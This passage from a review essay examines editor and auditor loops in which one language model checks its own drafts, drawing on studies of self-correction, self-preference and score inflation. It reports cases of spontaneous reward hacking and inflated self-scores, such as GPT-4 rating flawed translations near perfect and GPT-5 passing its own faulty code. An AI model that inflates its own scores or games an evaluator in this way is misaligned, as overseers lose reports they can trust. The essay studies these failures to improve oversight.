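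In this test, moving the text out of the model's turn recovered only about one in thirteen natural errors. Tsui treats this figure as a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch. A real auditor might do better, since it would have instructions, the source and perhaps a checklist. A few of the successes may be luck, though, because a second attempt at a problem sometimes works where the first didn't.

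The cause of the other 92 percent or so is unclear. The models may have lacked the knowledge, or they may have had it and failed to use it in either position. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. In its tests, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. If the hypothesis is right, the errors a strong editor leaves behind will be hard to correct, and results from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may be too optimistic for such an editor.

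### When the prompt asks for an audit

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to an auditor's situation by adding an instruction to check. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the cases where the model continued without correcting it. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In the comparison conditions, they also repeated the claim verbatim, labelled as a user message, a calculator's output, or an entry in a block of stored memory. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim.

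The labels made a large difference. The table gives the share of 30 arithmetic tasks in which each model rejected the claim.

| Model | Claim only in its own reasoning | Copy in a user message | Copy in a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 76.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

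At least one outside label produced a statistically significant rise in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and the significant rises ranged from 23 to 93 points. Models that already did well when told to audit had little room to improve. The differences for gpt-oss-20B could be due to chance, and in a very small test DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time, whatever the label.

Repeating a claim also draws the model's attention to it, which could explain the rise even if the label had no effect. Chen and colleagues tested this by placing the second copy inside the model's own reasoning, and the rate rose by only 6.7 points. With Qwen2.5-72B, they also set the copy apart with brackets or tags that carried no role. The rate reached at most 40 percent with these markers and 70 percent with the memory label. So roughly 23 points of the 53-point rise came from marking the claim off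 as a separate object, and 30 came from the label itself.

Stronger warnings didn't help the way moving the claim did. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered its rate of rejecting the wrong claim from 16.7 to 3.3 percent, and a warning about its arithmetic lowered it to zero. The model recalculated and often got the right answer, but it didn't identify the wrong claim. Final answers hardly depended on the labels. When told to audit, Llama-3.3-70B got the right final answer in 70 percent of cases but never rejected the wrong claim.

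If an auditor works out the correct dose but returns no finding, the wrong dose stays in the draft. Silent correction is therefore a miss in an editor and auditor loop, though it is good enough for someone who only wants the answer to a sum. Whether the model explicitly rejects the error is a better measure for a loop than the final answer, which Tsui scored.

The experiment still gives the model more help than an auditor gets. Chen and colleagues knew which claim was false and repeated only that one, whereas an auditor receives a whole draft and has to find the error. They also inserted the errors themselves and selected cases in which the model had already failed to respond, so their rates don't apply to ordinary text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests that auditing in a fresh conversation removes the trigger, because the draft arrives as outside input, but did not measure this effect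 directly.

Labeling a claim as coming from outside the model's reasoning doesn't protect against an instruction to trust it. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim in its final answer 83 percent of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but 3.3 percent when it was in the memory block. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for the memory block to 70 percent. An auditor prompt that introduces the draft as already approved could likewise undo the benefit of moving the draft out of the model's own reasoning.

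### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

If a model defends text because it wrote it, it should also do so when someone offers a correction. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for this and found no clear effect.

Models wrote texts that had to meet requirements a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. The experiment used drafts that broke a requirement, each paired with a single small edit that the program had confirmed as a fix. Two models then decided whether to accept the edit. The model that had written the draft decided in its original conversation. A model from a different family saw the draft in a new conversation that didn't mention who wrote it. Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit.

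Over 85 drafts from four families of models, the writers rejected 15.3 percent of the good fixes and the fresh models rejected 20.4 percent. The writers' rate was 5.1 points lower, whereas a bias toward their own drafts would have made it higher. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −12.9 to +2.7 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, and Guey and Bougault caution that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. In an earlier trial with 27 drafts, both groups accepted 84.0 percent of the fixes.

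The comparison is weakened by the fact that the fresh model was always a different model from the writer, and some models are stricter than others regardless of who wrote the draft. The writers' rejection rates stayed between 13.7 and 17.5 percent in all four families, while the fresh models' rates ranged from 8.8 to 43.6 percent. Drafts by Llama-3.3-70B produced a gap of −28.2 points mainly because the models that judged them rejected so many edits. To isolate the effect of authorship, the same model would have to judge the draft once in its original conversation and once in a new one. Guey and Bougault suggest instead that every other family judge each draft, which would at least average out the differences in strictness.

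Accepting a fix is also a different task from finding an error. The proposed edit shows the model where the problem is and what to change, so the model only has to accept or reject it. An auditor starts with a draft that may contain no errors. The result therefore applies to the step where the editor receives findings, and is little evidence about the auditor's search. Even for the editor it is incomplete, because every edit in the comparison was good and a model that accepted any proposal would have scored perfectly.

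The result weighs against the broader claim that a model resists changes to text simply because it wrote it. When the writers rejected a fix, 38 of their 39 stated reasons were supposed flaws in the fix, such as a required name spoiling a limerick's rhyme. The other was a preference for the original. This evidence is weak, because stated reasons may not be the real ones and another language model sorted them. The experiment did not test self-preference in scoring, a separate effect in which a model rates its own text too highly.

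### Editors that do not use correct feedback

An editor can also fail to act on a correct finding for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models use nearly ideal feedback. When a model answered a problem incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution, but a filter removed the answer from its feedback. The first model then tried again, with all earlier attempts and feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds.

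Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, were tested on nine tasks. They improved quickly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percent below that ceiling on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 percent below it on a set of difficult science questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after feedback had shown those options to be wrong.

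Better feedback helped. With explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3 percent of the 30 AIME problems, 26.7 points (eight problems) more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Forcing the model to avoid its earlier wrong answers also helped, but didn't close the gap. Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the subject as possible causes.

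Jiang and colleagues sorted the errors that remained and found that most came from models failing to use clear and accurate feedback. Madaan and colleagues had found the reverse in their failed cases, where the feedback was usually wrong and the refining step was seldom to blame. The two findings are compatible. When the auditor is poor, the editor rarely receives correct feedback, so its failure to use such feedback seldom shows. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare a model's own answers with answers by others, so their result isn't evidence that models resisted the feedback because the answers were their own.

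The problem appears smaller in newer results on everyday requests, but it is still present. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often a revised response resolved the issue a user had complained about. On naturally occurring examples, a large model resolved 70 percent of the issues without seeing the complaint and 89 percent when it saw it. A small model resolved 26 percent without the complaint and 53 percent with it.

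## Rating one's own text too highly, round after round

An auditor that scores drafts can let a weak one through even if it finds every flaw. It may flag a summary as vague and still give it 9 out of 10. If the loop releases any draft that scores 8 or more, the inflated score does as much harm as a missed error. One possible cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text higher than independent judges do.

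### What counts as self-preference

Let $m(t)$ be the score a model gives to text $t$, and $h(t)$ the score independent judges give it on the same scale. The difference $m(t) - h(t)$ is the amount by which the model over-rates the text. If a model gives its own text a high score and independent judges do too, the difference is near zero and the high score is deserved.

A positive difference doesn't yet show favouritism, because some models are lenient with everyone. The useful comparison is between the model's over-rating of its own texts and its over-rating of other writers' texts:

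$$P = \overline{(m-h)}_{\text{own}} - \overline{(m-h)}_{\text{others}}$$

Suppose independent judges give every summary in a set 6 out of 10, while a model gives its own summaries 8 on average and everyone else's 7. The model over-rates its own by 2 points, but 1 of those is leniency it shows to every summary, so $P$ is 1. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of texts are about equally good and equally hard to judge.

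Missed errors can also raise a score, and the score alone doesn't show whether the auditor missed a fault or noticed it and still scored the text too highly. A tester can find out by asking for a list of faults along with the score. If the score is high, a fault that is on the list was judged too generously, and one that isn't was missed.

### Recognising one's own writing

Much of the later work on this subject responds to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, and the models tended to prefer their own summaries.

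Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to test whether recognising one's own text is connected to preferring it. After 500 examples, both models were right more than 90 percent of the time. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred it. In one of the two news collections, swapping the labels on the summaries also reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so that they favoured the text labelled as theirs.

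These results suggest that recognition causes preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't prove it. They also didn't measure the true quality of the summaries, so some of the preference may have been deserved. They do have indirect evidence that some of it wasn't. When two models judged the same pairs, their rates of choosing their own summaries added up to more than 100 percent, so they can't both have been right.

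An auditor in a loop usually evaluates one draft without another to compare it to. When the models were given a single summary, only GPT-4 could distinguish its own from others with any real accuracy, and it very rarely labeled any text as its own.

### Newer tests that control for quality

A better test looks only at cases where the model's own answer is worse, since the model would then be wrong to choose it. Several studies took this approach and still found that models favored their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test is also flawed, because a model that got a question wrong probably doesn't understand it well and is likely to judge anyone's answers to it badly.

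Their control replaces the model's losing answer with a losing answer by a different model. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over a better reference answer, the measure for each question is

$$\Delta s = s(\text{own losing answer}) - s(\text{another model's losing answer})$$

Only a positive average counts as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments, applying this criterion to 37,448 evaluation pairs, and found that only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

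They also repeated the news-summary experiment. On one collection, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summary 49.2 percent of the time, 17.8 percentage points less often than it voted for inferior summaries by other models. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used only 59 summaries and GPT-5 decided which were inferior. Still, the result removes the earlier evidence that GPT-4 favoured its summaries because they were its own.

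Some self-preference remained after the control, mostly in larger models. On a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 62.0 percent of the time, 19.3 points above the control. More bias also remained on open-ended tasks, such as following everyday instructions, than in mathematics. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so the researchers used the method from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which uses the judgments of a panel of three other models as a stand-in for true quality. That panel may have its own biases.

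All of these tests ask a model to choose between two texts. An auditor more often checks one text against a list of requirements, which is what Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied. They used 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as both writers and judges. For two of their three tasks a program could determine whether each requirement was met. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of failed requirements in texts by model $G$ that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. Their measure is

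$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

A ratio of 1 means the judge is no more lenient toward its own failures than toward other models'. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models removes the effect of the judge's general leniency.

On simple writing instructions such as "no commas", nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On programming problems, most judges were significantly more lenient toward their own code. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so the rates behind its ratio are probably low. To check whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups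 and was zero in the easiest one.

That is strong evidence that GPT-5 passes its own faulty code too readily, but the cause may not be favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may misread it the same way when it judges the result. The control for difficulty used the average accuracy of all 12 judges, so it can't account for problems that are especially hard for GPT-5. The faulty program gets through in either case, but hiding the author's identity might reduce favouritism and would not correct a repeated misreading.

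The third task was the closest to medical editing. The models judged replies to health questions against criteria written by people, and a majority vote of five models served as the reference. After subtracting each judge's average leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100. The small Gemma 3 4B had the largest excess, at 10.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5 too many and Llama 4 Maverick showed no excess. The true bias may be larger, because the five voting models came from the same families as most of the judges. Judges were more likely to overrate their own text on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit, and an auditor's checklist consists largely of possible faults.

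A label saying who wrote a text may affect a judge's score more than who actually wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of generated text, to remove the influence of writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. But *Structured but Fragile* (2026), in a smaller test where ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok scored plans for defending computer networks, found that putting the judge's own name on a plan produced an average change of zero over 108 comparisons.

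Models may also prefer machine-written prose in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models preferred model-written texts to human-written ones, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own texts. Guey and Bougault similarly found that models don't clearly resist good fixes to their own drafts. Together, the 2026 results support a modest self-preference that varies a lot by model and task and is much smaller than the early studies suggested.

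### How selection inflates the score

Even a small bias can grow when a loop uses the biased score to decide which revisions to keep. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) measured this growth over ten rounds. It tested three closed models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini) and three open ones (LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE) on translation into English from four languages with relatively little training data. It also tested the closed models on mathematics and on writing a sentence from about 30 given concepts. In each round, the model criticised and revised its latest text, and the program kept the revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

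Xu and colleagues used two statistics. The first is the average over-rating of $n$ texts, where $\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]$ is the score the model is expected to give text $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its true quality:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\right)$$

An average can hide a lopsided pattern, because a few large errors in one direction can cancel many small ones in the other. The second statistic, distance skewness, detects this. Pair each text with every text in the set, itself included. Let $D$ be the average absolute difference between the two over-ratings in a pair, and $S$ the average absolute value of their sum. Then

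$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

It is 0 if over-ratings and under-ratings mirror each other exactly, and 1 if the model over-rates every text by the same amount.

A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, with a minimum score of −25. Most of the experiment used a computed metric instead of human judgement, but a graduate student also scored 50 translations from Yoruba per model before the first revision and after the tenth. The averages were as follows.

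| Model | Human score, first draft | Human score, round 10 | Own score, first draft | Own score, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.6 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.9 | −0.7 |

By round ten, GPT-4 rated translations as almost free of errors when they still had the equivalent of three major errors each. An auditor giving these scores would have passed nearly every text. GPT-4's bias had risen from 8.1 to 14.6 points and its skewness from 0.45 to 0.69.

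GPT-4 did this, for example, when translating a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. It wrote that "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which gets the number, the animal and the medical result wrong. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated". The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

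The translations became more fluent and easier to understand over the rounds, as measured by a separately trained metric, but their quality as translations did not improve. This combination is dangerous in a medical text because a reader who has only the English version will probably trust it more as it gets smoother.

The inflation follows from the rule for keeping revisions. Write the auditor's score as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the draft's true quality and $e$ is the auditor's error. A draft can win a higher $s$ by being better or by appealing to the auditor for some irrelevant reason, and the rule can't tell the difference. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed across the candidate drafts, the expected share of the winner's advantage that is real is

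$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

Suppose the drafts differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the auditor's errors have a standard deviation of 3. On average, only a tenth of a high score's lead over the mean then reflects better quality, so a draft that scores 5 points above the mean is on average just half a point better. The recorded score can't fall, because the program discards every revision that scores lower, so the text would appear to improve steadily even if the auditor assigned scores at random.

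Scoring the winning draft again only partly corrects the overrating. The second score will tend to be lower if the draft won because of a lucky first score, but it will be high again if the draft won because the auditor always scores a certain phrasing highly.

Xu and colleagues also tested selection without revision. Three open models each produced several translations of a sentence, scored them and kept the one they rated highest. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.75 points with a single translation, 19.8 with the best of 8 and 20.9 with the best of 32. Over the same range, Mixtral's bias rose from 12.4 to 18.5 and DeepSeekMoE's from 14.8 to 18.5. More candidates gave the models more chances to find a translation they overrated.

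This selection effect would occur with any imperfect scorer, including a different model, so a growing bias isn't in itself evidence of self-preference. The experiment does little to separate the two explanations. In the closest comparison, GPT-4 and Gemini rated translations from an outside system too harshly, then paraphrased them and rated the paraphrases more generously, even though quality had fallen. This suggests that they prefer their own style, but they may have missed the errors that the paraphrasing introduced. Missed errors certainly explain some of the bias on the concept task, where the auditor only had to report missing words that a simple text search would have found.

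Better feedback reduced the bias. The models' translations improved when a separate scoring program with access to a correct translation pointed out the errors. In the mouse example, GPT-4's human score rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. The program didn't supply corrections, so GPT-4 was able to repair the sentence itself once the program had pointed out the errors. In ordinary use, however, an auditor has no correct translation to consult. Larger model size also limited the bias, which levelled off after the fifth round in LLaMA2-70B but kept growing in the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

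### Scoring inside a shared conversation

Scores can also drift upwards when revisions aren't selected by score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), every revision replaced the one before, whatever its score. "Reward hacking" means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The experiment resembles a full editor and auditor loop, but it always ran for five rounds and had no pass verdict.

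The texts were 23 college application essays written by people. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both auditor and editor. As auditor, it gave written feedback and scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. As editor, it used the feedback and scores to rewrite the essay. The model had the same scoring guide in both roles as the 23 human raters, who had studied or taught humanities subjects. Three raters scored each version, and no rater saw two versions from the same run.

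With GPT-3.5, the auditor and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The auditor's scores then rose and levelled off at a high value, while the human scores fell in the last round. Only in grammar did both keep rising. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human raters' scores for its later versions were rising too, so the gap was less serious.

A sample run with GPT-3.5 shows that small edits could raise a score. The auditor gave the original essay 5 for detail, with the comment that it lacked vivid sensory description. The editor changed phrases such as "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled loudly", and the auditor then gave the essay 8, with praise for its vivid sensory descriptions. Two rounds later the editor returned the essay unchanged, and the detail score fell from 9 to 7. A loop with a threshold of 8 would have passed or rejected the essay depending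 on when it stopped.

Pan and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 score the same essays with the same scoring guide, but without showing it the conversation that had produced them, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If GPT-3.5 had over-rated the essays because it recognised its own writing, it should have done so here too, so the inflation must have come largely from the conversation.

The experiment also varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds of that conversation. When both roles saw the same number of rounds, the auditor's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Context length can't explain this, because those two roles saw more in total than two roles with one round each. Pan and colleagues suspect that with identical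 context, the editor and the auditor misread the scoring guide in the same way. With only 23 essays, though, the test could have missed a real gap.

The two experiments therefore point to separate causes. In the translation study, the models saw only the latest round, and scores rose under a rule that kept only higher-scoring revisions. The essay study had no such rule, and scores rose where the editor and auditor shared a history. A loop with both features could be affected by both causes, although neither study tested that combination.

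### The surgical abstracts

In Abiola and colleagues' study of surgical trial abstracts, GPT-4o rewrote each abstract once at each of two lengths, and no score determined which version to keep. The only doubt is whether a model can score its own rewrite fairly.

The scoring followed CONSORT, a checklist of what reports of randomised trials should contain. It had 14 items, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, what harms occurred and who paid for the trial, and the maximum score was 25 points. GPT-4o gave the originals an average of 9.06 points and its own rewrites 16.46 at 250 words and 17.12 at 300.

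In the earlier test on 20 published abstracts, GPT-4o's agreement with two experts was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.86), and GPT-4o showed no consistent bias towards higher or lower scores. This supports the score of 9.06 for the originals, which are also published abstracts. It is much weaker evidence for the scores of the rewrites, because GPT-4o wrote those itself, following a prompt that asked for the same checklist items.

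Much of the gain is probably real. The original abstracts lacked many required facts that GPT-4o could take from the trial report. A registration number is either in the abstract or not, and the share of available points for registration rose from 24 to 62 percent. The share for describing how patients were assigned rose from 13 to 60 percent. GPT-4o also had to quote the words that justified each score, which makes it harder to award points without evidence. General leniency would raise the scores of both originals and rewrites, so it would mostly cancel out in the difference.

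Self-preference would not cancel out, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole gain. If GPT-4o favoured its own text as much as GPT-5 did on the health questions, that would add about 1.2 points on a 25-point scale. The largest bias in that study would add 2.7 points. Both are well below the 7.4 points that the shorter rewrites gained. These estimates are rough because the models and tasks differ. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found relatively low self-preference in GPT-4o.

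Some individual gains are harder to accept without a check, such as the rise in points for reporting harms from 37 to 80 percent in the shorter rewrites. While developing the scoring, Abiola and colleagues compared GPT-4o with experts on five abstracts, and in two of them GPT-4o gave the point for harms when the experts did not. They also describe the rewriter's input inconsistently, in one place as the abstract and the full text, and in another as the abstract with only the introduction and methods. Trial reports normally describe harms in the results section. If the rewriter did not receive that section, it must have taken the harms from elsewhere, invented them, or written something vague that the scorer accepted.

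Two earlier studies cited by Abiola and colleagues also give reason for caution. In one, abstracts that GPT wrote from full trial reports met fewer CONSORT items than the originals. In the other, raters judged abstracts edited by GPT-4 to be worse than the authors' own. Abiola and colleagues used much stricter prompts, which may explain their better result, but they also used a different scorer.

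An independent scorer could settle how much of the gain is inflation. Experts would score a random sample of originals and rewrites in mixed order, without knowing which was which. The inflation is then the same difference as before, with the originals as the other writers' texts:

$$\overline{(m-h)}_{\text{rewrites}} - \overline{(m-h)}_{\text{originals}}$$

If the experts' scores rose by 5 points and GPT-4o's rose by 7.4, then 2.4 points of the gain would be inflation, but the rewriting would still be a clear success. Adding rewrites by a second model to the sample would show whether GPT-4o favours its own text or model-written text in general.

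Independent scoring would not check the facts, because an abstract can earn full marks for giving the number of patients even if that number is wrong. Abiola and colleagues inspected samples by hand during development but did not audit the figures on a large scale, and they call for such an audit before any journal uses a system like this. The audit has to compare each number in the rewrite with the trial report, and a program could check many of them.

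## Errors that both roles share

An auditor that has no bias towards its own writing and works in a fresh conversation can still pass an error, because it would have made the same error itself. A short argument leads to the conclusion that this must sometimes happen in a same-model loop:

1. The editor and the auditor run on the same weights.
2. Some of the editor's errors come from something those weights get wrong, such as an outdated dose.
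3. A new role prompt doesn't supply a fact that the model lacks.
4. So some of the editor's errors will get past the auditor, however the builder words its role.

The editor and auditor share weights by definition, so that claim needs no test. The claims about where errors come from and what a prompt can add each hold for only some errors.

### How far the argument holds

An editor's error may be a slip that most other calls would avoid, or it may be one the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat their errors. They asked models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama series trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between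 samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A stronger editor therefore makes fewer slips, but its remaining errors are more likely to be ones it makes every time.

A model that makes self-consistent errors also has trouble detecting them. Tan and colleagues asked four models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of "True" as a score. They then measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Depending on the model and the questions, the result was 0.67 to 0.85 for errors that varied and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent errors. This check, which resembles a very simple audit, did worse on self-consistent errors but usually stayed above chance, so a model can sometimes show doubt about an answer that it never changes.

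Many errors don't come from a missing fact. In *Critical or Compliant?*, giving the model a list of error types was enough for it to catch most of the omissions it had been missing. When a fact is missing, a builder can add it to the auditor's prompt, usually by including the source. The claim that a prompt can't supply what the model lacks is true only of a prompt that changes the role without adding information.

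The argument therefore applies to errors that the model makes on nearly every call and that nothing in the auditor's context contradicts or points out. The small models Tsui tested corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of their own natural errors when those errors appeared in a user's message, as one would expect if many of them were of this type. But neither Tsui nor Tan and colleagues studied edited documents, so their figures don't show how common such errors are in, say, a rewritten guideline.

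### False beliefs, reading habits and faulty instructions

The two roles can share an error in three ways, and the remedies differ.

The editor and auditor can share a false belief, meaning that the model's weights reliably produce the same wrong statement in both roles. Suppose a regulator has lowered the maximum dose of a drug from four tablets a day to three, and the model learned only the old limit. The source doesn't mention a maximum, but the editor adds "never take more than four a day", and the auditor accepts it as common knowledge. A current reference text would expose the error, and a model with newer training data might too.

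The editor and auditor can also misread the source in the same way. If the source says "take biweekly", the editor may interpret this as every two weeks when the doctor meant twice a week. The auditor has the source, but it interprets the word the same way and reports that the texts match. The error doesn't come from a missing fact about the drug, and sending the source again won't help, but an instruction to list ambiguous words might.

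*A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (Villaplana and Malý, 2026) presents a set of prompts for profiling political candidates. In tests, the model that wrote a profile missed some systematic errors when it checked its own work, including errors in citation format and choice of terms, and a tendency to describe past results as inevitable. Villaplana and Malý now supply an auditor prompt for use in a separate conversation, ideally with a different model. They report the missed errors as a lesson from testing but give no counts.

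A different model may have the same habit, though. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine were wrong, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction where most human readers saw none.

Finally, both roles can receive the same faulty instruction. Suppose the builder's style guide states that half of a 10 mg tablet is 2.5 mg, and both prompts include the guide. The editor writes 2.5 mg, and the auditor confirms that the draft follows the guide. The model may well be able to do the arithmetic correctly, but the auditor is instructed to treat the guide as the standard. Using another company's model as the auditor doesn't fix the error, because that model would check the draft against the same guide.

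### Nine rounds of Claude checking Claude

Calboreanu's audit shows how these possibilities affect a real loop. The system, AEGIS, consists of seven Claude agents that work through a backlog of more than 2,100 tickets. Each agent follows its own instruction file, and an eighth file contains rules for all of them. The eight files total 7,152 lines. Claude models wrote the files, and Claude also audited them over about five weeks, using a new session for each round.

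| Round | Files the auditor read at once | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |

The auditors worked from a checklist with seven headings, including version numbers, labels, permissions and the names of the data fields that agents pass to each other. An auditor that reads one file at a time can't find mismatches between files, so in later rounds Calboreanu gave the auditor the sending and receiving agents' files together and prompted it to compare them field by field. The checklist and prompts were not final until after the study.

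Because of these changes, the falling counts don't measure how well a fixed audit works. With each round, fewer defects remained and the auditor could find more kinds of defect. Fixes also created new defects. In round five, removing a setting from one file made a line in the change history wrong, and the auditor found the error in round six. Calboreanu adds that the later prompts may have become tuned to the kinds of defect already found.

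In round nine, Claude found nothing more to report when it checked files that Claude had written against a checklist that Claude models had also written. Calboreanu calls this internal consistency from the viewpoint of a single model family, and doesn't claim that the files are correct. If Claude misreads a rule the same way each time, all eight files can agree and still be wrong. The study also didn't test whether the agents worked better after the fixes.

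The zero could also be luck, which is why Calboreanu recommends two clean passes in a row for future audits. The study stopped after one because time was limited and another full round would have been costly. If one defect remains and each audit has a one-in-three chance of missing it, requiring two clean passes instead of one lowers the chance of stopping too early from one in three to one in nine. A second pass doesn't help if the defect falls in a blind spot, because the auditor would miss it both times.

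AEGIS gives a reason to doubt that two passes are enough. Its most consequential defect, the mismatched field name, was not found until round eight, although the auditors in rounds six and seven had also read all eight files. Unless a fix in round seven introduced the mismatch, both of those auditors missed it. If it had been the only defect left at that point, the stricter rule would have ended the loop before it was fixed.

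### Four vendors and five planted defects

Calboreanu tested whether other companies' models would find what Claude missed by writing a small public specification of four files and 114 lines, with five seeded defects. One leading model from each of four vendors audited it three times, using the same checklist and without the answer key.

| Model | Average found, out of 5 | Missed | Unplanned findings per run |
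|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 5.00 | Nothing | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 5.00 | Nothing | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 4.67 | A mismatch between two files, in one run | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 4.00 | An outdated reference, in every run | 0 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini each found all five defects on their own, as many as the four models found together. Most of the other findings pointed to real inconsistencies that nobody had planted.

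Calboreanu considers this direct evidence against a shared blind spot, reasoning that the other vendors' models would otherwise have missed what Claude missed. That is a fair test of whether all four vendors' models share a blind spot, but not of whether Claude has one of its own. If Claude does, the other models should catch what it misses, and all three found the mismatch in every run. The mismatch was also the same type of defect that Claude's auditors found so late in AEGIS. Claude's one miss in three runs could easily be chance, but it doesn't count against the worry about same-model auditing.

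Finding all five defects doesn't rule out a high miss rate, because an auditor that misses 45 percent of such defects would still find all five about one time in twenty. Running the audit three times helps to identify chance misses but adds no new defects. The defects were also planted, whereas a shared blind spot would concern errors that Claude makes without noticing. In addition, the checklist directed every model to the right kinds of error. Calboreanu did not have the other vendors' models audit the AEGIS files themselves, which would be the obvious next test.

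### How independent a different model is

Using another company's model as the auditor helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors. Their weights differ, but they may have learned from much of the same text in similar ways.

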